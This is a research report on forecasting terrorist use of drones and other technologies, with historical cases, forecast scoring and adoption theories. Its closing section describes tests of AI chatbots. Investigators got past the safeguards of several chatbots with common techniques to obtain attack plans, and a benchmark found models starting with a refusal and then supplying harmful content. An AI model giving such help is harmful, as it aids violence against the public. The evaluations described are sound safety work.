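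The group could use these supplies well because it held cities, factories and large stores of munitions. It trained pilots and recruited engineers from several countries, and a unit under its weapons-manufacturing committee kept records of the flights. Forms from 2015, which Iraqi forces later found in Mosul, had checklists for each flight and a list of mission types to tick. The list included bombing about a year before the group first killed anyone with a drone. The modifications were cheap and easy to copy.

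The first known deaths from an Islamic State drone came in October 2016, when a bomb hidden inside one killed two Kurdish fighters who were examining it. That was closer to a booby trap than an air strike. In January 2017 the group released a video of nearly a dozen attacks in which drones dropped explosives with some accuracy, and such attacks soon killed people too.

By that spring the Islamic State was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, described a day early that year when 70 drones flew, with twelve overhead at one point. He said the Iraqi advance had nearly stopped and his side could respond only with small arms.

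The programme then shrank quickly. During the summer, American aircraft destroyed workshops, depots and pilot schools, and killed eight commanders said to be responsible for the drones. DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, changed its software to block flights over much of Iraq and Syria. The Islamic State lost Mosul in July. In September there were only seven reported drone sightings. Nobody can say how much each setback contributed, but losing the city deprived the group of workshops, supplies and nearby targets at once.

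### What drones changed in the fighting

Drones let the Islamic State see and strike behind its enemies' front line, which previously only the side with aircraft could do. Drone crews guided suicide drivers through the streets of Mosul and corrected mortar fire. Near Raqqa, in Syria, a soldier told French journalists in June 2017 that drones were bombing his side's supply routes and ammunition stores 15 or 16 times a day. A Mosul resident said nobody could leave the house without constantly checking the sky.

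The drone bombs killed few people, however. Military officials believed they had killed more than a dozen. Even if the peak lasted only three months, the group would have carried out roughly 180 to 300 attacks, which works out to about one death for every 15 to 25 attacks.

The true toll was probably higher. Rassler writes that the bombs injured dozens, but he also quotes a surgeon in Mosul who estimated in February 2017 that his hospital was receiving at least ten drone casualties a day, or about 280 a month. If the surgeon was right, the reported figures omit most of the wounded and may omit some of the dead. But even several times as many deaths would be a small share of the thousands killed in the battle, and the Islamic State still lost.

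It is harder to show that drones gave the Islamic State an advantage over its other methods, because nobody has compared the same units' attacks with and without them. Thomas had a stake in the question, since the Pentagon was putting $700 million into a crash programme against small drones. Better evidence is that the group's enemies copied it. By April 2017 Iraqi security forces were also dropping munitions from consumer drones, even though they had artillery and American air support. They are unlikely to have done this if the method had been useless. This is enough to count the Islamic State's drone programme as a real gain for the group, although it did not visibly change total harm.

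### Did complex attacks become mainstream?

*From Targeted to Targeters*, a master's thesis completed at the US National Intelligence University in July 2021, forecast that terrorist drone use would go from a niche threat to a mainstream one within five years. The government later released the thesis without the student's name. The student was arguing against scholars who thought terrorists would not progress to complex drone operations, and cited RAND's phrase "niche threat" as an example of that view. But RAND had been assessing attacks on the United States, while most of the thesis's evidence came from wars elsewhere.

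Robert Bunker found 24 cases between 1994 and March 2015 in which groups used drones or tried to. Håvard Haugstvedt and Jan Otto Jacobsen later found 440 attacks, nearly all of them between August 2016 and March 2020. The thesis calculates an increase of 1,712.5% from these counts, but they aren't comparable, because Bunker's includes scouting flights and foiled plots. The concentration of the attacks is more informative. Of the 440, 98% took place in the Middle East, and the Islamic State and the Houthis, a Yemeni movement backed by Iran, carried out about 81%. That leaves roughly 85 attacks by eleven other groups, so "niche" was a fair description at the time.

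In the thesis, the student doesn't define "mainstream" and defines "complex operations" so broadly that using several drones at once is enough. By that standard, two of the three groups in the case studies had already carried out complex operations. The PKK, a Kurdish group that was fighting Turkey, sent nine armed drones against Turkish targets in November 2018. The student also credits Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group in north-western Syria, with launching 13 drones against Russian forces in January 2018, though others have disputed who was responsible. Neither attack killed anyone. Yet the student gave the PKK 8 points out of 10 and judged it just short of complex operations.

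HTS fits the forecast best. It created a specialised drone unit and its own workshops, and used attack drones against tanks, artillery and command posts in the offensive that overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024. One drone reportedly killed the head of military security in the city of Hama. But infantry still had to take the ground, and the government's army was collapsing. Ukrainian intelligence also reportedly sent HTS about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators.

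The PKK continued to attack Turkish forces with drones, but there is little public evidence that it became much deadlier with them. Its most serious claim concerns an earlier explosion, which killed seven soldiers in November 2018. The PKK said a drone had caused it, while Turkey blamed faulty ammunition. In May 2025 the PKK announced that it would disband.

In 2021 the third group, Boko Haram, used consumer drones only to scout and film. The student expected it to catch up with the other two by 2026. It did not, but the Islamic State's West Africa Province, which had split from it in 2016, attacked a Nigerian army base with armed drones in December 2024 and wounded five soldiers. The original Islamic State was making such attacks eight years earlier.

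Other groups did much more damage, as the following attacks show.

| Attack | Group | Where its drones came from | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi, January 2022 | Houthis | Iranian support and imported parts | 3, in an attack that also used missiles |
| Homs military academy, Syria, October 2023 | Unidentified | Unknown | At least 89 |
| Southern Israel, 7 October 2023 | Hamas | Consumer models, and its own designs with Iranian help | About 1,200, nearly all killed by gunmen |
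| US base in Jordan, January 2024 | Iraqi militias | Iran | 3 |
| Tel Aviv, July 2024 | Houthis | Iranian support and imported parts | 1 |
| Army base near Binyamina, Israel, October 2024 | Hezbollah | Iran | 4 |
| Police helicopter in Amalfi, Colombia, August 2025 | Dissidents from FARC, according to the government | Probably consumer models | 13 |

Excluding Abu Dhabi and 7 October, where other weapons were involved, these attacks killed at least 110 people, most of them in Homs. The Homs attack shows that a drone can kill many people at once when they are gathered in the open, but nobody claimed it, so a forecaster can't tell what sort of group was capable of it.

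Armed drones have also spread to groups that don't appear in the table. Jihadists in Mali and Burkina Faso began dropping explosives from drones in 2023, and militants in north-western Pakistan had done so by 2025. The thesis was right that armed drones would become common, at least among groups fighting wars. It is less clear that complex operations have become common, even by the thesis's broad definition, because many of these attacks still involve one drone and one small explosive.

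### Groups with a state behind them

The most capable groups had help from Iran. The Houthis have hit targets well over 1,000 kilometres away, which is beyond the range of any off-the-shelf drone. Iran gave the Houthis designs, technical help and training, although they also bought parts on the world market. Hezbollah, which began its drone programme much earlier, also owes most of its success to Iran.

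American troops' experience shows how much this support matters. According to the US Army, enemy drones killed none of its soldiers between 2016 and 2018, when the main threat was the Islamic State's modified consumer models. *From Targeted to Targeters* quotes that record but disputes that it amounted to success, since drones had killed American allies. In April 2021 the US commander in the Middle East confirmed the region's first explosive-drone attack on American forces, in Erbil, Iraq. Iran-backed militias later waged a campaign against American bases, which CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, dates from October 2023 to February 2024. One of their drones killed three soldiers in Jordan. CNAS dates the fighting in the Red Sea, where the Houthis used drones and missiles against ships, from November 2023 to May 2025.

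These attacks belong in a separate reference class from attacks by groups that buy their own drones. A forecaster who combined the two would overestimate what an independent group can do, especially at long range.

Hamas had Iranian help and launched 35 attack drones of its own design on 7 October 2023, but its most useful drones that morning were small commercial models. They knocked out observation towers, cameras and communications along the Gaza border, which delayed the Israeli response while gunmen crossed. This is probably the clearest case of simple drones greatly helping attackers, even though the gunmen did nearly all the killing.

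The Colombian attack is better evidence of what a group can do without a state sponsor. But FARC's successors had money from the drug trade, remote territory to practise in, and decades of experience with explosives. Few people plotting an attack in Europe or North America have any of these.

### The forecast for Western countries

In February 2017, during the battle of Mosul, the forecasting company Stratfor, now part of RANE, predicted that it was "only a matter of time" before an Islamic State supporter attempted a drone attack in the West. It said such an attack would probably be much less deadly than a shooting or a vehicle attack, and that panic in a crowd might injure more people than the device did. In the same analysis, Stratfor correctly predicted that drone attacks in Mosul would become less frequent, because a besieged group would struggle to replace the drones it lost.

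These are the best-known Western cases in which plotters used drones or intended to.

| Date | Plotter | Role of the drone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Rezwan Ferdaus, Massachusetts | To fly explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol | Arrested after an FBI undercover operation |
| 2018 | Hisham Muhammad, Bury, England | To attack soldiers or police | Arrested before an attack |
| 2023 | Mohamad Al Bared, Coventry, England | Built for the Islamic State to use abroad | Convicted |
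| July 2024 | Thomas Crooks, Butler, Pennsylvania | To survey the site of a Trump rally | Killed one spectator with a rifle |
| November 2024 | Skyler Philippi, Nashville, Tennessee | To attack an electricity substation, according to prosecutors | Arrested after an FBI undercover operation |
| May 2025 | Ammar Said, Michigan | To scout an army site before a shooting, according to prosecutors | Arrested after an FBI undercover operation |
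| October 2025 | Suspects in Antwerp, Belgium | To attack politicians including the prime minister, according to prosecutors | Arrested before an attack |

None of these drones killed anyone. Crooks's case is the only one in the table in which a drone contributed to a completed attack, and he could have scouted the site without one. His motive remains unclear, so the attack may not have been terrorism. The table is probably incomplete for 2025 and 2026, because details of a plot often emerge only at trial.

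Whether RANE's forecast came true depends on what counts as an attempt. If a foiled plot counts, the forecast came true within two years, because Muhammad supported the Islamic State and had begun preparing a drone. If someone has to launch the drone, the forecast was a false alarm in February 2022 and remains pending until February 2027. The claim about deaths has held up so far only because no completed attack has tested it. For comparison, the lorry attack in Nice killed 86 people.

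### Why the West has been different

RANE's main explanation was the availability of munitions. Consumer drones were easy to buy in the West, but light, deadly munitions for them to drop were hard to find. In Mosul, grenades and other military explosives were widely available, while a plotter in the West would have to make his own explosives. Even the Islamic State's trained team in Paris had trouble with homemade explosives in 2015.

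Cheap drones have killed people mainly in places where armed groups already had plenty of explosives, such as Syria and Colombia. In 2019, the authorities accused a man in Pennsylvania of using a drone to drop small homemade bombs near his former girlfriend's house, and nobody was hurt. The case suggests that one person working alone could combine a drone with explosives, but the result wasn't very dangerous.

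A shortage of explosives can't be the whole explanation, since some Western terrorists have made powerful bombs. The Manchester bomber, for example, carried his into a crowd himself. Anyone willing to do that gains little from a drone, which would carry less. RAND made this point in 2008, and the targets in the table fit it well. Most of the plotters who wanted to attack with a drone had chosen a guarded or fenced-off site, or a politician with bodyguards. Terrorists have had easier ways to attack a street or a Christmas market.

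Police work matters too. Three of the four American plotters in the table were dealing with undercover FBI agents or informants, so it is hard to judge what those three could have achieved alone.

Defences against drones explain much less. They protect only the places where someone has installed them, so they can't have prevented attacks on ordinary crowds. American agencies were also slow to acquire them. A 2018 law gave the Department of Homeland Security wider powers to counter drones. But *From Targeted to Targeters* cites an official inspection of several agencies, which found that the border service and the service that guards federal buildings had acquired no counter-drone equipment by 2020.

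Flying a drone is not much of an obstacle, because consumer models automate most of what once took skill. The remaining difficulty is explosives. If that is right, drones would raise the risk in the West most from plotters who already have military explosives or who want to reach a target they can't approach on the ground.

### What the war in Ukraine has made easier

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led to the heaviest use of drones in any war so far. In 2024 the Ukrainian government set aside $2 billion to produce at least a million first-person-view drones. These cost a few hundred dollars each, and a pilot steers them through a live video feed from the front of the aircraft. Russia launched more than 1,000 long-range attack drones a month between September 2024 and February 2025.

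The war could help terrorists get more drones, and ones that fly faster and farther. Mass production and falling prices allow a group to lose many drones and keep attacking. Some commercial drones now fly at more than 80 miles an hour and need little training to control. Newer software also makes drones easier to fly, and AI may increasingly help them find their targets.

Some specialists forecast in 2025 that the war would therefore set off a new burst of terrorist drone use. They said such use changes little for years and then advances suddenly, as it did with the Islamic State between 2014 and 2018. They thought most groups had since copied the Islamic State's methods, with the Houthis' long-range attacks as the main exception.

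The argument is strongest for groups that already hold territory. HTS reportedly received drones and instructors from Ukraine, and was using first-person-view drones in combat by late 2024. Many foreigners, including Colombians, have fought in Ukraine, and any who learned to fly attack drones took that practical skill home. People with that skill matter more than videos of the fighting, which terrorists anywhere can watch.

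Much less has changed for a small cell in a Western country. Ukraine's huge numbers of drones depend on factories, a national budget and thousands of trained pilots. Most of the coordinated "swarms" in news reports are several drones, each with its own human operator. In June 2025 Ukraine showed that attackers could hide drones inside an enemy's country and launch them close to their targets. It smuggled more than 100 into Russia in lorries and struck several air bases. But its security service had spent about eighteen months preparing and had a state's supply of explosives.

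Cheaper drones also do not solve the shortage of munitions. That shortage could ease if military explosives leak out of Ukraine in large quantities after the war, as weapons did from the Balkans in the 1990s. Police would have reason to watch for such leaks more closely than for drone sales, since millions of people own drones.

The Western table lists two plots to attack with an armed drone between 2011 and 2023, and two more in 2024 and 2025. This could be the start of the predicted burst, but with only four cases, the increase could easily be due to chance or to police and journalists paying more attention to drones. The forecasters also didn't define a burst. One reasonable test would be whether, by 2030, terrorists without state support have killed ten or more people with a drone in a country at peace.

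### Scores

| Claim | Cut-offs | What happened | Candidate signals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gormley, about 2005: a low-probability, high-consequence threat for now | 2010, 2015 | No successful attack with a converted aircraft by either date | Official exercise and a hobbyist's demonstration | Right at both dates, but about a different kind of aircraft |
| News report, 2006: remote-controlled aircraft are a virtually unstoppable terrorist weapon | 2011, 2016 | Experiments and surveillance flights; first known killing in October 2016 | Some buying by armed groups | False alarm at both dates, narrowly at the second |
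| RAND, 2008: a niche threat to the United States | 2013, 2018 | Plots but no completed attack | Combat use by a group with state support | Right at both dates |
| Gartenstein-Ross, before 2016: not worth much concern | None stated | The Islamic State's programme of 2016 and 2017 | Consumer product; buying networks and a dedicated unit, mostly hidden at the time | Miss |
| RANE, 2017: an Islamic State supporter will attempt a drone attack in the West, with few deaths | 2022, 2027 | A foiled plot in England in 2018; no known launch or death | Consumer product; dedicated unit; combat use; propaganda | Right if a foiled plot counts, otherwise a false alarm at five years; pending at ten |
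| Rassler, 2018: expect armed drones in more places, from more groups and in larger numbers | 2023, 2028 | Spread to several wars by 2023 | All those above, plus buying networks | Right in war zones at five years; pending at ten |
| *From Targeted to Targeters*, 2021: terrorist drone use will be mainstream within five years | July 2026 | Armed drones common among groups at war; HTS succeeded, Boko Haram lagged; no known killing in the West | Consumer product; dedicated units; combat use; propaganda | Right about armed use in war zones, unproven on complexity, wrong so far for the West |
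| Specialists, 2025: the war in Ukraine will bring a new burst of terrorist drone use | 2030, 2035 | Early signs among groups that hold territory | Consumer product; combat use by states and HTS; some direct training | Pending |

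## Which early signals told real gains from false alarms

Twelve of the nineteen claims about online instructions, encryption and drones are clear enough to compare. Five were about real gains, and seven were false alarms.

Three of the five gains were announced in advance. In 2010 *Inspire* promised that a reader could build a working bomb at home, in 2015 Comey described how the Islamic State moved recruits to encrypted apps, and in 2018 Rassler expected armed drones to spread to more groups. Skeptics missed the other two. Gartenstein-Ross had dismissed terrorist drones before the Islamic State built its programme, and Breivik's bomb in Oslo went against Kenney's argument that online material is a poor substitute for training. Three of the five cases are open to dispute. Nobody has ruled out outside help for the Boston bombers, who used *Inspire*, and Breivik killed far more people with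 guns than with his bomb. Rassler's forecast counts as a signal of a real gain only if at least one later group gained from drones as the Islamic State had.

The false alarms are Freeh's warning about encryption, the scare about messages hidden in pictures, Weimann's warning about an online university, the 2006 report on remote-controlled aircraft, Schumer's warning about garage gun factories, the 2017 advice to "brace for worse", and RANE's forecast of a drone attack in the West. RANE's forecast counts as false only if an attack requires someone to have launched the drone.

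Of the seven claims left out, the FBI and ATF's about bomb-making manuals and Morell's about Paris were right about use, but no gain was proven. Wray's phone count was about the past. Gormley and RAND were sceptics who proved right. *From Targeted to Targeters* largely repeats Rassler's forecast, and the outcome of the forecast about Ukraine is not yet known.

| Signal | Foreseen real gains (of 3) | Misses (of 2) | False alarms (of 7) |
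|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated buying through supply networks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dedicated units with training and a safe place to practise | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Consumer products that take over the skilled work | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Successful use in combat | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Propaganda and manuals | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Demonstrations by officials or researchers | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Statistics from an interested agency | 0 | 0 | 0 |

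Some of these entries were judgment calls. Breivik had a farm to practise on but no unit, so the Oslo attack counts only under manuals. Al-Qaeda's Saudi branch published a training magazine but gave its readers nowhere safe to train, so Weimann's claim doesn't count under units either. The last row is empty because both claims that came with agency statistics were left out.

### How much the ratios can bear

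Dedicated units appeared before three of the five real gains, misses included, and two of the seven false alarms. Adding one case with the signal and one without it to each group gives rates of (3 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 0.57 for real gains and (2 + 1)/(7 + 2) = 0.33 for false alarms. The likelihood ratio is 0.57/0.33, or about 1.7.

The same calculation for the empty row gives 1.3, only because there are more false alarms than gains. A score of 1.3 is therefore no evidence that a signal can tell real gains from false alarms. The next table shows the effect of changing one coding decision for each of four signals.

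| Signal | Ratio | One decision changed | New ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying networks | 1.9 | Treat the purchases before the 2006 report as too scattered to count | 3.9 |
| Dedicated units | 1.7 | Count al-Qaeda's training magazine as a unit | 1.3 |
| Propaganda and manuals | 1.6 | Count the films the Islamic State shot from drones in 2014 | 1.9 |
| Consumer products | 1.3 | Leave out 3D printers, which took over only part of the work | 1.7 |

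Each of these changes is defensible, but together they allow almost any ranking. If a forecaster starts at 20%, evidence of a buying network would raise the estimate to 33% under the first coding and 49% under the second.

The cases also overlap heavily. All five entries in the row for dedicated units come from the Islamic State, so the figure of 1.7 is much weaker evidence than it would be if they came from five separate organisations.

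The two false alarms in that row mainly concerned attacks in the West, while the drone unit and the coaches' base were in Syria and Iraq. RANE's *Beyond the Buzz* (2017) drew this distinction at the time, noting that the Islamic State could make many kinds of effective bomb but that its supporters elsewhere kept struggling to make reliable ones. Al-Qaeda had similar trouble even with people it had trained in person, such as Najibullah Zazi, who plotted to bomb the New York subway in 2009. RANE expected drone skills to be just as hard to pass on to supporters elsewhere.

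Counting a unit only when the expected attackers belong to it removes RANE's forecast from the row and raises the ratio to 2.6. The rule is sensible, but adopting it after seeing the results can easily mislead us, so it needs testing on other cases.

### Why some signals deserve more weight

Forecasters can't use the counts to rank the signals, so they have to consider what resources and risks each one requires of a group. A group with no serious plan may well publish a magazine article about a technology, but it is unlikely to spend scarce money, assign people or risk exposure to pursue it.

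Buying through a network takes money and persistence, and each order can attract the police. The Islamic State could already buy this way before it wanted armed drones. Rassler cites an investigation that traced parts in the group's roadside bombs to 50 businesses in 20 countries, most of which seem to have sold them lawfully. But a purchase doesn't show that the goods work. In 2002 a group of men in Virginia bought aircraft guidance equipment for Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistani militant group. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues quote an email complaining to a seller that equipment sold as good for five miles lost its signal after 200 metres.

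A unit with somewhere safe to practise can build tacit knowledge and keep it when members die. Scholars of organisations say a group has learned something only once the knowledge no longer depends on the person who first acquired it. The Islamic State's mission forms helped preserve knowledge in this way by letting commanders compare flights and pass on what worked.

A consumer product can remove the need for practice. DJI launched its Phantom quadcopter in January 2013 with the promise that "you can fly your Phantom the moment you receive it". It cost less than $2,000, while the surveillance drones that Libyan rebels had received two years earlier were worth at least $100,000 each. World sales of commercial drones rose from 128,000 in 2013 to 1.14 million in 2015. Sales growth like this means that many more people can use a technology, but almost none of the buyers are terrorists, which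 is why consumer products often precede false alarms.

Combat use shows that a method works against an armed enemy. This signal's ratio is 0.9 without the Islamic State's scouting flights before its first drone killing and 1.3 with them, and neither figure is evidence either way. The usual difficulty is that what works in a war may not work for a plotter elsewhere.

Propaganda scores about as well as units, but the sample probably inflates its score. Four of the twelve claims are about instructions, so manuals were bound to be present, and nobody collects the manuals that led to nothing. For example, Bahrun Naim, the Islamic State's Indonesian coach, published a 47-page guide called *Nuclear for Dummy* that covered radioactive "dirty" bombs, but no terrorist is known to have set one off. A fuller count of such material would lower the ratio, perhaps by a lot.

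Demonstrations are also easy to stage, and the person giving one has time, skill and no fear of arrest. In September 2013 a German activist landed a small drone in front of Chancellor Angela Merkel at a rally, showing that a drone could get close to a politician. In 2018 somebody tried to kill Venezuela's president with two drones, and both missed. The Houthis did kill senior Yemeni officers at a parade in January 2019, but they used an Iranian-designed aircraft that could carry far more than a consumer model.

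Groups hide the most expensive signals, which seriously limits their value to a forecaster. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point obtained the Islamic State's drone records only after Iraqi forces captured the building that held them, and it published its analysis in January 2017, after the bombing had begun. If we counted only what outsiders could see beforehand, buying networks would drop out of the drone miss and their ratio would fall to 1.3.

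Outsiders had one good clue, a photograph of an Islamic State command post following a battle live on drone video. Harmon, Holden and Sasnett (2016) published it in *Not Cleared for Takeoff* and remarked that the post could have passed for a Western special forces headquarters. The Islamic State first killed with a drone a month later.

### The adoption curve

Three theories are meant to predict which technologies militants will master. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues describe an adoption curve in which militants fail at first, the commercial product improves, militants make a breakthrough with it, and they then compete with companies and governments.

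According to Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues, groups without a state's help faced four barriers to using drones before 2014: short range, difficult controls, small payloads and high prices. Rezwan Ferdaus, who planned to attack the Pentagon in 2011, had counted on aircraft that could carry eight times as much as the ones he got. Cheap quadcopters then removed at least two of the barriers, control and price, and the Islamic State's breakthrough with drones followed.

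The remote coaches fit the curve less neatly, because its early stage in their case was Anwar al-Awlaki's preaching on YouTube, which the same study calls stunningly successful. The product also didn't improve much in the usual sense, since Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues accept that social media platforms hardly changed between Awlaki and the coaches. Instead, the audience grew, with Facebook going from 608 million monthly users at the end of 2010 to 1.4 billion four years later. Recruiters also became better at using the platforms, and encryption spread. Those are real causes, but if they count as "product improvement", the term could cover almost any background change.

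The Boston and Oslo bombings don't fit the curve at all. The bombers had no known string of earlier failures with the technique, and no new consumer product helped them make a breakthrough. The curve therefore describes the Islamic State's two successes and the spread of its drone methods, but it hardly applies to the other cases.

The paper says that success after early failure isn't inevitable, and that a group's first effort is sometimes a triumph followed by disappointments. That caveat is honest, but the pattern then allows early success, early failure and permanent failure, so no single case can disprove it.

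One remark in their 2019 study comes closer to a test. They thought militants' use of remote-controlled vehicles and boats was roughly where drone use had been ten years earlier, although the Houthis were already further ahead with boats. Drones broke through about five years after that point, so at the same pace vehicles would have done so in about 2024, though the study gives no such date. Broekaert and Clarke report in 2026 that terrorists have not yet used a self-driving car to deliver explosives. Self-driving cars are a different technology, but this still counts somewhat against a fixed timetable. Broekaert and Clarke also mention earlier threat assessments about virtual and augmented reality that misjudged how the Islamic State adopts technology, and the evidence for the curve includes no alarms of that kind.

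The last stage is probably the most useful. Both of the Islamic State's gains shrank quickly once opponents reacted, so forecasters should estimate how long a gain will last. Twitter, for example, suspended more than 1.2 million accounts for terrorist content between August 2015 and December 2017, and supporters who came back under similar names struggled to regain their followers.

### Cheap, simple and portable tools

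Cronin (2020), in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, starts from the technology rather than the group. She distinguishes closed periods of innovation, such as the nuclear age, in which governments develop expensive weapons in secret, from open ones, such as the late nineteenth century and the present, in which ordinary people buy new technologies and tinker with them. This lets people without training do, less competently but still well enough to kill, things that once required an army.

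Cronin's book *Power to the People* lists what such technologies have in common. According to a summary in Strategic Studies Quarterly, they are accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable and no longer cutting-edge. Her main historical case is dynamite, which cost 36 cents a pound in Oregon and armed the anarchist bombers of the period. Newspapers and undersea telegraph cables spread news of each attack. Cronin argues that such technologies have the most effect when combined.

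A review in War on the Rocks reports her finding that the vast majority of 1,291 bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many similar towns within that distance had no bombings. Factories stood near railways, mines and industrial cities, where there were also more people, labour disputes and targets.

Ease of use, one item on her list, explains most of the difference between the real gains and the false alarms among the twelve claims. Encryption programs in the 1990s were cheap but awkward to use, and model aircraft in 2006 were cheap and portable but difficult to fly. In both cases the alarm was false while the tool was hard to use, and the gain came soon after it became easy.

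Terrorists may ignore even a simple tool if they have an adequate alternative, which Cronin's list doesn't consider. Software for hiding messages in pictures had nearly everything on the list, but terrorists who could get by with code words in ordinary email had little need of it.

### Money, organisation and need

In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, Horowitz (2010) argues that whether a group can adopt a new way of fighting depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. He tested this adoption capacity theory on suicide bombing. The hardware is cheap, with a commonly cited cost of $150, but a group has to change how it recruits, trains and justifies its attacks. He therefore expected young groups to adopt it more readily than old ones with settled habits. The Palestine Liberation Organization, the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA all failed to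 adopt it in the years after Hezbollah made it famous in the early 1980s.

He also found that groups learn directly from each other. Before bombing two American embassies in East Africa in 1998, al-Qaeda sent operatives to Hezbollah to study its methods, despite deep religious differences between the two groups. Al-Qaeda already had money, weapons and committed members, but it still needed someone to teach it.

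Horowitz's research design is as valuable as his theory. The political scientist Robert Pape had argued that foreign occupation drives suicide bombing, but he had looked only at groups that used the tactic. When Horowitz included groups that didn't, from 1968 to 2006, occupation no longer predicted much. Anyone who builds a theory of terrorist technology from drones and social media alone risks the same error, because terrorists adopted both.

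In *The spread of military innovations*, Gilli and Gilli reanalysed suicide terrorism and concluded that it doesn't support adoption capacity theory once problems in the research design are corrected. They think groups adopt the tactic when they need a way past a technologically superior enemy. In a discussion published by H-Diplo/ISSF, they add that a group's age is a poor measure of its flexibility and its size would be a better one.

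The drone cases give some support to both sides. Capacity clearly mattered, since the Islamic State had factories, clerks and trained pilots. Age is a less convincing explanation. The brigade that ran its drones traced its roots to 2005, when its purpose was suicide attacks, so an established unit took on a new job without obvious trouble. Horowitz could reply that dropping grenades from a drone is only a small change in how a group fights, and that older groups manage small changes well. That may be right, but a forecaster would have to judge in advance how big the change is.

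The cult Aum Shinrikyo had physicists, chemists, a secure base and, by some estimates, as much as $1.5 billion. It still couldn't make a remote-controlled helicopter spray nerve gas in 1994, because the helicopters of the time weren't good enough.

The seven candidate signals leave out the most important factor, which is whether attackers need the technology. The Islamic State needed a way to strike enemies who controlled the sky, but a plotter in Europe can walk up to a crowd. The same unit, product and supply network would be much weaker evidence of a real gain if the attackers already had an easier way to kill.

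### Hype or the first stage?

The sharpest disagreement is over how to interpret a bungled attack. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues compare it to a start-up's rough first product, which engineers improve after customers complain. A sceptic who sees a jammed gun or a crashed helicopter concludes that the threat is exaggerated.

A failed first attack shows that somebody is interested in a technology, but the failure alone gives a forecaster almost no evidence about whether terrorists will later master it. If first attempts fail 90% of the time with technologies that terrorists later master, and 95% of the time with those they never do, the likelihood ratio of a failure is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. These failure rates are invented, but if they are roughly right, a failure would lower a 20% estimate that terrorists will master the technology to about 19%.

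The start-up comparison also fits some attackers better than others. A company survives a bad product and keeps the staff who learned from it, but Stephan Balliet, the Halle gunman, went to prison. By the researchers' account of how groups learn, his experience counts as organisational learning only if others adopt it. They might study his manifesto and video, but people who copy from a distance see only what an attacker made public and miss most of the trial and error behind it.

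A few early failures show what else to look for.

| Early failure | Further attempts | Unit and safe base | Product that fixed the fault | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo's helicopter, 1994 | A second, which crashed | Yes | No | The cult released nerve gas by hand in Tokyo |
| Junaid Hussain's coached plots, 2015 | Many, by him and other coaches | Yes | Partly, through encrypted apps | Coached attackers killed people in 2016 |
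| Islamic State exploding drones, by 2016 | Several | Yes | Yes, consumer quadcopters | First killing in October 2016, then dozens of bombings a month |
| Balliet's homemade guns in Halle, 2019 | None by him | No | Partly, through better designs | No proven gain from printed guns so far |

The Islamic State's drones had everything in the table's three middle columns. Rassler notes that Kurdish forces reported an attempted attack with an exploding drone in December 2015, ten months before such a drone first killed anyone. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues describe other early attempts in which the drone failed to explode, or exploded long after soldiers had captured it. The group kept trying, and moved from building whole drones to modifying commercial ones.

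Aum Shinrikyo abandoned its plan to use a helicopter and killed twelve people on the Tokyo subway by simpler means. The curve leaves out groups that give up after failing, which may be the most common response.

Four cases picked with hindsight can't prove the point, especially when both successes were the Islamic State's. A fair test would record each failed attack with a new technology as it happens, note what caused the failure, and check five and ten years later whether anyone had tried again and overcome the problem. Until someone does that, the reasonable course is to leave the estimate unchanged after a first failure and raise it if the same group tries again with a better product and somewhere to practise, provided it has no easier way to get the same result. Improvements in 3D-printed guns, for example, matter less to fighters like those in Myanmar who can get factory-made ones.

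## What tests of AI assistance measure

Forecasters concerned about drones or encryption had to wait for attacks to find out what the technology added, because they couldn't randomly assign it to some militants and not others. Researchers can get closer to such an experiment with AI by giving volunteers harmless tasks that need skills similar to those used in attacks. But most headlines come from simpler tests of whether a chatbot will answer a dangerous question.

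An AI's answer leads to harm only if somebody understands it, acts on it and succeeds where they would otherwise have failed. Tests that check only whether the AI gives the answer therefore measure the risk of harm least directly. Tests of what people can do with the answers measure it more directly, especially when people have to do the work by hand.

### Whether chatbots answer

In spring 2026, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that each chatbot produced a feasible plan in under twelve hours. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Every chatbot's safeguards responded at some point, such as by refusing a request or suspending an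 account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques.

GAO accepts that the information wasn't new but is concerned about speed, because the chatbots assembled in hours what GAO thinks would otherwise take weeks or months. That could matter even if a plotter would eventually have found everything, because a longer search gives the police more time to notice him and him more time to lose interest. But "weeks or months" is GAO's estimate, because no second team attempted the same job with only a search engine. Its investigators were also professionals who could carry on after a suspension without fearing arrest. Like earlier demonstrations by officials, this one shows that something is possible but not how often a real attacker would manage it.

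A benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions, allows wider comparisons. *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) gives the first results from a benchmark on terrorist uses of AI built by Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit. The group tested 27 models with almost 2,500 requests and judged that about a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they began with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content, so a program that looked for refusals only at the start of an answer would have overstated their safety.

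The benchmark compared the models' answers with what a competent person might have found online in a similar time. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on the pilot run, the testers gathered this material by having software run equivalent web searches, then graded the difference. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public material, which partly answers the objection that everything is already online. But the benchmark had no comparison group of people, and no novice had to use either the answers or the search results. A determined plotter may also find more than an automated search would, since he can consult books, forums and acquaintances.

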